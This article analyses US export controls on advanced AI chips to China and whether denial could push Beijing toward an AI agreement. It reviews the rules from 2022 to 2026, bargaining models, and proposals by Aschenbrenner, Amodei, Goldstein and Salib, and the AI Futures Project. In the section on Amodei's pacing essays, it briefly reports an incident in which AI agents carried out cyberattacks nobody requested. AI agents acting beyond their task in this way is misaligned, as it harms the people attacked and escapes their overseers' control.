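# Denying China advanced AI chips to bring about a bargain: the argument and its critics

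## What chip denial is and what it is meant to prevent

Some American strategists want the United States to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips away from China. Without the chips, they argue, China could not build AI strong enough to win a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), a lead in power so large that its holder can secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and keep that position. They add that if Chinese leaders saw they could not win, they would rather sign an agreement on AI than keep racing. Critics reply that China may see the policy as an American bid for dominance and retaliate, or even go to war. Others object that the United States gives up its leverage by refusing to sell the chips.

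Chip denial means preventing China from buying, making, smuggling or renting advanced AI chips. Export controls are the main instrument.

### Compute and who controls it

Developers train and run AI models using compute, the processing power supplied mostly by specialised chips in data centres. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, treat compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. Training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, takes more compute than any other part of development. Running the finished model also takes compute, so a country's stock of chips limits how many copies it can run at once and how much work they can do. Researchers also need compute to test new designs in smaller runs before they commit to a large one. Compute for these experiments would matter more under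 recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems in repeated rounds. A laboratory with more chips could then run more AI systems as researchers.

A government that wants to hold back a rival's AI development has good reason to restrict chips rather than the other inputs. Algorithms and datasets are easily copied, but chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues point out that a government can count chips, withhold them, and often detect their use, since a large training run needs thousands of them in a building that draws a great deal of power. They also caution that compute is not the only factor, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware and some dangerous narrow systems need little compute. The usual example of getting more out of hardware is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models on a few thousand chips that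 Nvidia had weakened for export, using careful programming to compensate for the slow connections between them.

The United States can withhold advanced AI chips because only a few firms, nearly all of them in allied or friendly countries, are involved in making them. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the leading chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, and South Korean and American firms supply most of the fast memory they use. Gregory Allen, in CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, put the combined American, Japanese and Dutch share of advanced chipmaking equipment at nearly 90 percent of world sales in 2023, the year the Dutch and Japanese governments announced their own export controls. The United States applies its controls to foreign factories through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims jurisdiction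 over goods made abroad with American technology.

*The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) gives a general account of why this kind of position gives power. It argues that a good exposes its buyers to a cutoff when it is essential, has few substitutes and comes from a concentrated set of suppliers. Its historical case is nitrate, which Germany needed for explosives in the First World War but could not import from Chile after the British navy blockaded Germany. The paper puts integrated circuits since 1980 in the same class. China's dependence was real when the controls began. Allen cites a Georgetown University review of 21,088 Chinese military contracts from 2020, in which every purchase of AI chips specified an American product.

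### What a decisive strategic advantage would be

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a DSA as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to sustain that position indefinitely. A country that has the better air force for ten years does not meet this standard, and neither does one whose rivals can still do it terrible harm when it pushes them too far.

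Writers on the subject describe several ways AI might carry a country that far. AI systems might design new weapons or defences faster than human engineers could. They might also be used for cyberattacks, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the possibility of one that disables a rival's means of retaliating. Patell and Guest add unusually skilful influence operations. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes two degrees of success. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. A "strategic monopoly" would let it overturn the nuclear balance as well, for instance by using AI to find submarines and mobile missile launchers that now survive by hiding.

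All of these depend on a large lead, which a small head start could supposedly become if better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays did much to spread the idea, thought that a lead of months could be decisive during a rapid burst of self-improvement. But AI might instead spread through economies gradually, as steam power and machine tools did. In that case, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues, the leading country would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that an AI system able to overwhelm a country equipped with today's models might give no such advantage over a country whose models were only slightly behind. Researchers therefore dispute whether a DSA is possible at all. Patell and Guest think this is "not at all clear" and stress that a country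 seeking one would first have to make retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, bearable.

Chip denial can have two aims that are easily confused, stopping China from getting far ahead and keeping it far behind. The first is enough to prevent a Chinese DSA, since China would have no DSA if it were level with the United States or slightly behind. The second is more ambitious and needs a further reason. Strategists who want a bargain have one, since they want Beijing to conclude that it cannot win. But the wider the American lead, the more reason Beijing has to fear an American DSA.

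### Denial, punishment and compellence

Advocates often describe the policy as deterrence, which is partly accurate. Around 1960 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways of discouraging an attack. Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with retaliation, as a nuclear arsenal does, while deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed, as a well-defended border does.

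A simple inequality shows the difference. Suppose a state makes an attempt only if

p × V − C > 0,

where V is the value of the prize, p the chance of winning it, and C the cost of trying, including whatever the other side does in return. Punishment raises C. Denial lowers p. Either can bring the left-hand side below zero, and then a state that reasons in this way stays put.

Thomas Schelling, the economist and strategist, added a third idea in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He coined the word compellence for pressure that aims to make a rival do something, whereas deterrence aims to keep it from acting. A state that wants to deter can draw a line and wait indefinitely, and it succeeds if nothing happens. To compel, it has to make the first move and keep up the pressure until the rival complies. It must also say what would count as complying and by when, and the rival must believe its promise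 to stop afterwards. Compliance is also harder to disguise under compellence, because a government that refrains from an attack can always say it never planned one, while a government that signs an agreement under pressure visibly gives way.

By itself, chip denial removes a means. If the controls work, Chinese developers lack the compute whatever their leaders decide, so the controls don't depend on persuading those leaders. The policy becomes deterrence by denial, in Snyder's sense, only if Chinese leaders see that their chances have fallen and give up or scale back the attempt.

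Getting Beijing to sign an agreement and live under it is compellence, because it requires Beijing to act. Satisfying the inequality is not enough to achieve this. A lower p makes racing less attractive, but a state that stops racing can wait, build its own chip industry and sign nothing. Making an agreement better than waiting requires something more, either a threat of worse to come or an offer of something China wants. The two purposes also call for different controls. The ideal control for pure prevention is permanent and has no exceptions. For compellence, Washington needs something it can credibly give in return, and if that is chips, the control cannot be permanent.

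### The export rules from 2022 to 2026

The rules have been much less steady than either purpose would require. They began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, restricted the sale to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. BIS later described the aim as limiting China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. The restrictions covered the whole country, whereas earlier rules had singled out military buyers. According to Allen, resellers inside China had reliably got the chips to the military despite those earlier rules.

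The 2022 rule applied to a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a scale that regulators now call total processing performance, or TPP (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold.

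Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, essentially the same chips with connections slow enough to avoid the controls. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection-speed condition and added a measure of performance per unit of chip area, so that companies could not get round the limit with smaller chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of about 2,370 was just below the 2,400 at which a lower tier of controls began.

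In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. The same rule brought more foreign-made goods under American jurisdiction, according to a law firm's summary, Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Two further rules followed in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted data-centre chip unless its designer was approved or the foundry could show otherwise. The AI Diffusion Rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would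 not enforce the rule, and never did.

That administration halted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, let them resume three months later. In December 2025 it agreed to exports of the H200, a far stronger chip, in return for a 25 percent fee to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into regulation on 15 January 2026. Officials, who had until then refused licences for such chips by default, would now decide case by case. Under the text in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States, the recipient must screen its users, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the country.

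Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that when the H20 was the best chip Nvidia could sell to China, the best chip available in America had 23.6 times its total processing performance. Once Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, the ratio fell to 3.54, the same as under the original 2022 rule. These figures compare single chips and do not measure how many each country has.

None of these rules did much to stop Chinese companies from paying for remote access to Nvidia's best chips, which they could not freely import, in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to stop this. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China,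 Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP, added up across any data centres that work as one system. That is roughly 760 H200s, at about 15,800 TPP each, which is a small cluster for frontier training. The control also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after it has bought the chips. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

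To curb smuggling, the same rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The rule also gives foundries fewer ways to overcome the 2025 presumption when the chip's designer comes from a country to which exports need a licence, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

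Even so, the rule is not a complete ban, because officials will judge remote-access licences case by case, with no presumption of refusal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the rule's purpose as preventing the circumvention of existing restrictions and makes no demand that Beijing could meet. In Schelling's terms, that makes the rule denial. The idea of using it to obtain an agreement comes from strategists, not from the announcement.

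The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. As an "interim final" rule, it binds companies at once, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise it. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence. On 23 November the Commerce Department also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, and six other Southeast Asian entities. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps on hold until 10 January 2027 a rule that would apply the restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates.

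Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December 2026, treats withdrawing the H200 licences as a step Washington might still take, so the January policy on direct sales still stands. Under that policy, officials approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle (*US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026). But Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

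## The case for using chip denial to reach a bargain

The remote-access rule of November 2026 includes no demands on Beijing, so strategists who want an agreement have to explain how a chip shortage would produce one. They reason that people settle when the alternative looks worse. China would have little reason to accept limits on an AI race it expected to win, but it might welcome limits that also bound the United States if it expected to lose. The economist Noah Smith takes this view, writing in his newsletter Noahpinion (2026) that China is much more likely to cooperate on AI safety if American capabilities are "comfortably ahead".

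### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The country with more compute gets the lead in AI and keeps it.
2. Chip denial widens the American lead in compute, or at least stops it from shrinking.
3. Chinese leaders come to see that they cannot win.
4. Once they see this, they prefer an agreement to more racing.
5. The United States has something to offer that China wants, and would really hand it over.

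If all five hold, Beijing signs.

Compute can decide the lead only if it matters so much that China cannot make up for a shortage with better algorithms, stolen secrets or copies of American models. Anthropic, the American AI company, has argued hardest that it matters this much. Its representative Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. But in two scenarios for 2028 that Anthropic published in May 2026, democracies keep a commanding lead only if policymakers, besides restricting chips, disrupt Chinese efforts to distil American models (train new models on their outputs).

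The record so far fits poorly with the premise that chip denial can convince Beijing it is losing. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three months while Washington was tightening its controls. Defenders may be right that the gap would be even smaller without the controls, but a lead that exists only by comparison with what might have happened is unlikely to persuade Beijing.

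Denial also has to reduce China's supply of compute by more than Chinese factories, smugglers and foreign data centres can replace. It has to continue to do so, because its effect depends on the ratio between the two countries' stocks of chips, and both keep adding to them. Washington also has to stick to the policy, which it did not do when it allowed H200 sales to China.

The third premise is that Chinese leaders see AI as a race with a winner and accept that their own chip industry cannot make up for the denied chips in time. Asia Society denies that AI has a clear finish line and points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. A leader who agrees would treat a two-year deficit as a reason to work harder.

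A small model shows what a change of belief can do. Treat the outcome of the race as a prize worth 1, and let p be China's chance of winning it. Let c be what racing costs China and a what it costs America, including the danger of losing control of the AI. China accepts a deal that gives it a share x of the prize if

x > p − c.

The United States accepts if 1 − x > (1 − p) − a, which comes to

x < p + a.

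Any share between the two limits suits both sides. If p is 0.4 and each side's cost is 0.1, the range runs from 0.3 to 0.5. If denial cuts p to 0.2, the range shifts to 0.1 to 0.3 but is no wider. Worsening China's odds, by itself, therefore gets Washington better terms but does not make a deal possible where none was before.

Denial does more when the two governments disagree about the odds. Suppose Beijing puts China's chance of winning at 0.5 and Washington puts it at 0.1. Then China insists on at least 0.4 of the prize, the United States will give at most 0.2, and no deal is possible. If years without good chips bring Beijing's estimate down to 0.2, it will settle for 0.1, and a deal becomes possible anywhere between 0.1 and 0.2. So the strategy looks best when Chinese overconfidence is what prevents a deal. Among other simplifications, the model assumes that the two sides can divide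 the prize and will keep their word, but a decisive strategic advantage is hard to divide.

China might not prefer an agreement even if it lost hope of winning. It could instead wait for its own chip industry to catch up, try to sabotage American projects or, in the worst case, start a preventive war. Its leaders may also distrust arms control itself. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts a conversation between its writer and a counterpart in Beijing. When the writer reminded him or her that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

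Advocates disagree most about what the United States should offer China in the bargain, and most of the differences between their plans follow from this. They have proposed chips, a share in the benefits of AI, a promise to leave China's government alone, and American restraint in AI development.

### Winning first and then offering terms

Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that the United States and its allies should first build a healthy lead, of perhaps two years, and then offer China a deal "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win". By then, he reasons, Chinese leaders will know that they have lost and that negotiating is their only option. China would get a guarantee of noninterference in its affairs and a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, it would accept a nonproliferation regime and common safety norms. Aschenbrenner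 prefers a deal to simply winning because he wants to avoid a standoff or a last-ditch Chinese attack on Western AI projects.

His precedent is the nuclear nonproliferation regime, in which the United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology if they gave up nuclear weapons, and backed the arrangement with its military power.

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an earlier safety treaty "fanciful" because breakout, a secret or sudden dash to superintelligence by one party, would be too easy and too rewarding. The nuclear treaties of the 1980s left each side with thousands of warheads, so secretly building some more gained a party little, whereas cheating on an AI treaty would gain it far more if a few months' lead is decisive. He therefore thinks a deal can last only after the race is practically over.

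He is much less sure that chips will settle the race. He praises the export controls as prescient, but he expected China to get enough compute despite them. In 2024 he estimated that Huawei's AI chips gave two to three times less performance for the money than Nvidia's. He thought China could bear that because making the chips is only a small part of what a data centre costs. He expected electricity to be the scarce input for the largest clusters, and in the previous decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the whole United States had. He counted on an American advantage in algorithms, which he thought might soon be worth as much as a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. Chinese spies could erase that advantage by stealing the algorithms, so his most urgent demand is for better security at American laboratories. A government that relied on chip denial and followed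 him on everything except security would have no reason to expect the clear victory his offer depends on.

A second difficulty is timing, because once the United States is sure to win, it has little need for China's agreement, and China has little means of holding it to its side of the deal. Aschenbrenner believes that a lead of a couple of years could let the United States destroy China's nuclear deterrent. With that power, only its own goodwill would hold it to a promise of noninterference. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a state that will become stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength.

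Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a more gradual bargain in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure the chip supply chain and block or delay its rivals' access to chips. In a passage that *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes, the coalition would use its AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)". It would also offer the benefits of AI, Amodei's carrot, to more and more countries in exchange for their support. He compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s for sharing civilian nuclear technology. As the coalition grew, it would isolate its worst adversaries until they were better off giving up the competition and taking the benefits too.

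Chip denial plays an indirect part in this bargaining argument. It helps the coalition pull ahead, and the coalition's military strength and membership then put pressure on the holdouts. Aschenbrenner addresses his offer to China, whereas Amodei would start with all the other countries.

The two also differ on the terms of the bargain. Aschenbrenner would promise to stay out of China's internal affairs, while Amodei asks countries to support the coalition's "strategy to promote democracy". According to *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, in a later stage of that strategy the democracies would use AI to defeat censorship in autocracies and help democratise them. The Chinese Communist Party might like the medicines and the economic growth, but it is hard to see why it would accept them from a coalition that hoped to end its rule, unless it had no alternative.

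### Using restriction as a threat

On 6 October 2026, soon after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower AI development, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib published a different plan in the online journal Lawfare. Its title is *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, and its subtitle is "Trade Throttling for Pacing". Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable AI models so that safety work can keep up. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will never agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling to encourage a mutual deal".

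The argument starts from a problem with any agreement that slows both countries equally. If the leader and the follower both drop to half speed, the follower stays behind and has formally agreed to do so. For Beijing to accept a deal, it has to be offered something better than that or face something worse without one.

A threat to throttle China's chip supply would reverse the order that Aschenbrenner proposes. He would restrict chips for years before making an offer. A government using the threat would announce its demand at the start, restrict chips if China refused, and hold off or relent if China agreed. In Schelling's terms, this is compellence in its proper form, because the pressure depends on what Beijing does.

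For such a threat to work, China has to be getting something it would hate to lose, and losing it has to be worse for China than pacing. Beijing also has to believe that Washington would carry out the threat, even though the American government takes a fee on H200 sales and American companies want the revenue. Finally, Beijing has to believe that signing an agreement would end the restrictions. If it expected Washington to hold it back anyway, it would refuse to sign and keep its freedom of action.

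If Goldstein and Salib are right about second place, the terms must also leave China some way of catching up. Advocates of denial who want the lead for its own sake cannot offer this. Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, for example, describe a window in which democracies can "lock in" their lead. But advocates whose main aim is to slow a dangerous technology can offer it, because they prefer a level position in a slow, supervised contest to a narrow lead in a fast one.

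### Negotiating first and restricting if talks fail

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, belongs to this latter camp. Its scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 under an agreement called Plan A. Kokotajlo put the odds of something like Plan A at 5 to 20 percent in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026.

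Plan A rests on four principles. The parties prohibit rapid bursts of self-improvement by AI systems. They publish what goes on in the data centres where developers train frontier models, including training methods. They let several companies in several countries reach similar levels. Finally, they make progress reversible. If the deal collapses, data centres built since the deal began are destroyed, so that nobody resumes the race with ten or a hundred times the compute they had when it stopped. Each country could, for example, build its new data centres where the other could destroy them without killing anyone.

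Under these terms Beijing would gain much more than chips. It would no longer have to fear that an American laboratory might suddenly pull ahead, and it could draw level, since the plan is for other countries to "catch up to the frontier". This largely answers the objection about permanent second place. In exchange, the United States would give up its lead over time.

Plan A would keep controls on the chip supply but use them for a different purpose. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the US and Chinese governments would tell the few companies able to design or make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers. The chips would go to secure data centres that both countries could audit. Washington already imposes similar controls on its own, and under the deal China would become one of the inspectors.

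Denying China chips to hold it back belongs to Plan B. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the group's Eli Lifland argues that the United States should first pause AI research and development as soon as it can, both to buy time and to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. In his view, it should resume development only if the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race whatever happens. It should then proceed as slowly as it can without losing, while trying to slow China down.

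Those who believe in leverage will object that pausing research before talks begin gives some of it up. The objection is partly fair, since a leader that pauses loses some of its lead. But a research pause does not lift the chip controls, so Washington could still bargain with them. It could also use its fallback to put pressure on Beijing by announcing beforehand which restrictions would follow a refusal, as governments do when they tie sanctions to a particular act. The controls already in force are not tied to AI talks in this way, so Beijing could reasonably expect them to stay whether it negotiates or not.

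*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models Plan A mathematically, suggests that leverage may not be the main obstacle. In its model, a country that restrains itself alone is exposed, but both countries gain if both restrain themselves. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because neither country can do better by stopping while the other continues. If so, Beijing needs good reason to believe that the Americans will stop too, rather than evidence that it is losing, and chip denial is poorly suited to providing that reason.

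People close to the AI Futures Project are unsure whether export controls help. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the group's blog, Marsh considers each side's best alternative to a negotiated agreement. If the race is zero-sum, anything that improves the American alternative worsens the Chinese one, which gives China more reason to deal. But it also makes racing more attractive to Americans and aggravates the security dilemma, in which measures one state takes for its own safety make the other feel less safe. Marsh adds that making the race less risky for the United States could shrink the bargaining range. In the model above, this lowers a, the American cost of racing, and therefore the most Washington will give. If p is 0.2 and a drops from 0.1 to 0.02, the top of the range falls from 0.3 to 0.22.

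On this account, controls help when Washington wants a deal and Beijing is reluctant, but do harm when Washington is the reluctant party, as it may be now. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Kokotajlo's list of useful steps, as 80,000 Hours summarises it, includes "enforcing or repealing export controls", so it does not settle which of the two would help.

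### Denial as a way to afford a slowdown

In two essays from autumn 2026, Amodei proposes another use for the American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argues that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He gives two reasons. Since the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. And in the incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. Even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, he writes, could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

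Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", taking into account how hard it is to verify compliance. The steps need not come strictly in this order. Amodei says coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

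In this argument, a lead gives a country time to slow down. A country that is twelve months ahead can slow down by up to twelve months before a rival moving at a steady speed catches up. Chip denial slows the rival, so the leader can slow down for longer. If compute decides the lead and the controls work, this can happen without Chinese leaders signing anything, and it does not require them to believe they are losing, prefer an agreement or trust an American offer.

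Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) restates the third step, saying that the United States should pursue coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". This sentence recommends the two policies together but does not make one a means to the other. Noah Smith argues roughly that controls might weaken China and so make it readier to talk, but Amodei does not say this here, and "holding the line" sounds as if he would not negotiate over the controls. One of his reasons for rejecting a pause as infeasible and undesirable is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which is an argument for prevention. His 2024 essay did contain a bargain, but it would be a mistake to read that bargain into these words. He does welcome talks, and in a footnote he applauds the White House for setting up a hotline with China for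 reporting AI incidents.

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei listed chip controls, along with transparency laws and the collection of data on jobs, among measures that "are not enough".

Whether the time gained would make up for the time lost to a slowdown depends on how long the slowdown has to be. Amodei's November essay proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve its successors. In the AI Futures Project's model, such a rule, applied from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day wait. If it kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland reports, the delay would be about two weeks for AI research and four weeks for white-collar work.

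If China did not slow down too, the longer waiting period would already use up most of the American lead, which Asia Society estimates at two or three months. The American position may be more comfortable than this suggests. American companies have unreleased models that may be further ahead than the public ones. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress largely follows from American progress, so slowing American progress would slow Chinese progress too. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect pacing to let China win the race misjudge Beijing's capabilities. *Agreements Have a Clock*, however, finds that domestic pacing rules can raise the risk for the whole world if they slow the leader late in the process, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability.

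Lifland disagrees with Amodei about whether a slowdown would need to last months or years. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and the American lead is nowhere near that long. If a few months are enough, the United States can use its lead to slow down for that long, and better chip controls are a sensible way to increase the lead. If the work needs a decade, no plausible chip policy can extend the lead that far, and an agreement with Beijing becomes necessary.

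Denial cannot fully serve both purposes at once, because each month that American developers spend on safety while China carries on takes a month off the lead that was supposed to convince Beijing it had lost. Aschenbrenner wants to "cash in" part of the lead for safety during the most dangerous period and still be so far ahead that China gives in, which is one reason he wants a lead of two years rather than two months. The better the United States can manage its own race safely, the less it needs a deal, which is Marsh's point about the shrinking range.

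### Total denial and the need for something to trade

A threat works only if Washington still has something to withhold, and if compliance brings relief. Beijing compares two futures, and it signs if

S + chips after signing > R + chips after refusing,

where S is what the agreement itself is worth to China and R is what going on without one is worth. Suppose denial is total and permanent. Then China gets no chips after signing and none after refusing, and the two terms cancel. Denial may still have lowered R, since racing without chips is a poor prospect. But it has taken chips out of the negotiation, and China gains none by being cooperative.

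Advocates can avoid this problem by offering China something other than chips. Aschenbrenner's noninterference and shared benefits would raise S without any chips going to China, and so would the American restraint in Plan A. A bargain of this sort is consistent with total denial. But that offer has to be attractive enough by itself, and China has to believe it while the United States is doing its best to keep China weak.

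Washington could also withhold all advanced chips now and release them once China signs an agreement. Supporters of the controls often have this in mind when they say that a country should give up its weapons as part of a treaty and not before one. The approach is coherent, because the threat requires only that chips would flow after an agreement. But American officials would have to say that the denial is not permanent, and a promise of chips would be hard to believe from people who have spent years arguing that no Chinese laboratory can safely have them.

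Relief in the form of chips would also weaken the agreement it was meant to secure. *Agreements Have a Clock* considers a follower that starts six months behind and violates the agreement. It needs 12 months to catch up if it has less compute than the leader, but only 4.4 months if it has equal compute, in which case deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. So the more chips the United States provides, the better its monitoring has to be. Plan A addresses this by putting chips only where both sides can watch them, which would make the relief safer for the United States but less valuable to China.

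The remaining option is to keep selling China some chips. When the Trump administration decided to allow sales of the H200, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that much would depend on the number sold. Millions of chips could upend the race, but the effects would be far less dramatic if Washington limited the numbers and used "each shipment as leverage". Limited sales would give China some extra compute, but they would also give Washington something it could threaten to stop. Rhodium Group describes the present choice as one between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, and thinks a middle path is more likely than either. The United States can still withhold H200 sales and remote access, since officials currently decide case by case whether to license them.

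Putting controls up for negotiation has drawbacks even if no negotiation follows. The Dutch and Japanese governments have less reason to keep their export controls if Washington may trade away its own. Companies that expect the rules to loosen will hold on to their Chinese customers.

How much Washington would have to offer depends on what it asks for. The Center for American Progress suggests beginning with an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns, a shared definition of the kind of security threat that would justify pacing, and a working group with a set meeting date. China might agree to these without any pressure over chips. A ten-year slowdown with inspectors in Chinese data centres is a much larger demand, and no author who proposes it expects China to accept it in exchange for a few shipments of H200s. The AI Futures Project, which has worked out the terms in most detail, would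 let China catch up in exchange.

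## The case that chip denial raises the risk of conflict

The bargaining strategy depends on Chinese leaders believing that they are losing the AI race. Critics answer that this belief also makes them more likely to do something desperate, so the objection gets stronger the better the policy works. While Chinese models trail American ones by a few months, Beijing can hope to catch up and has little reason to take great risks. If denial opened a gap of years, and Chinese leaders expected Washington to use it to gain a decisive strategic advantage, waiting would mean accepting American terms permanently.

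China could respond to chip denial by cutting off goods that American industry needs, sabotaging American AI projects, or pressuring Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the best chips. War could also start in a crisis that neither side wanted, because each feared that the other was about to pull ahead. China has already retaliated through trade, but the other dangers are forecasts, and there is no earlier AI race to check them against.

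### How a defensive measure comes to look like an attack

The chip controls are an example of the security dilemma. American officials present them as a way to keep dangerous capabilities out of hostile hands, but they can look to Beijing like part of a bid for supremacy.

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the American political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two models of how wars start. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state attacks because it thinks its opponents are weak or irresolute, as Hitler did in the 1930s. Firmness prevents war, and concessions invite further demands. In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe, but each arms itself, frightens the other, and takes the other's response as proof of hostility, as the European powers arguably did before 1914. Firmness then makes war more likely. The spiral continues because each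 government knows its own intentions and assumes the other side knows them too.

Two governments can draw different conclusions from the same policy. Suppose Beijing initially sees a 30 percent chance that Washington wants supremacy, and believes that a Washington seeking supremacy would certainly restrict chips. If Beijing thinks a purely defensive Washington would be 90 percent likely to restrict them too, then by Bayes' rule the controls raise its estimate only to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9), or 32 percent. If it thinks a defensive Washington would be only 10 percent likely to do so, its estimate rises to 81 percent. American officials who regard their own motives as defensive will expect the small rise, so if Beijing reacts to the large one, its reaction will look to them like aggression.

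In a 1978 article, Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. AI may meet both conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites analysts who expect AI to favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons, although others disagree. The second condition may hold because the same cluster of chips can train a model that discovers medicines or one that breaks into military networks.

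Washington has also made it harder to believe that it only wants to avoid falling behind. In September 2022, a few weeks before the first controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that in advanced chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible", which is more than that goal would require. The aim had support in both parties. Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, welcomed the remark as a change of strategy in a 2023 chapter, *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*.

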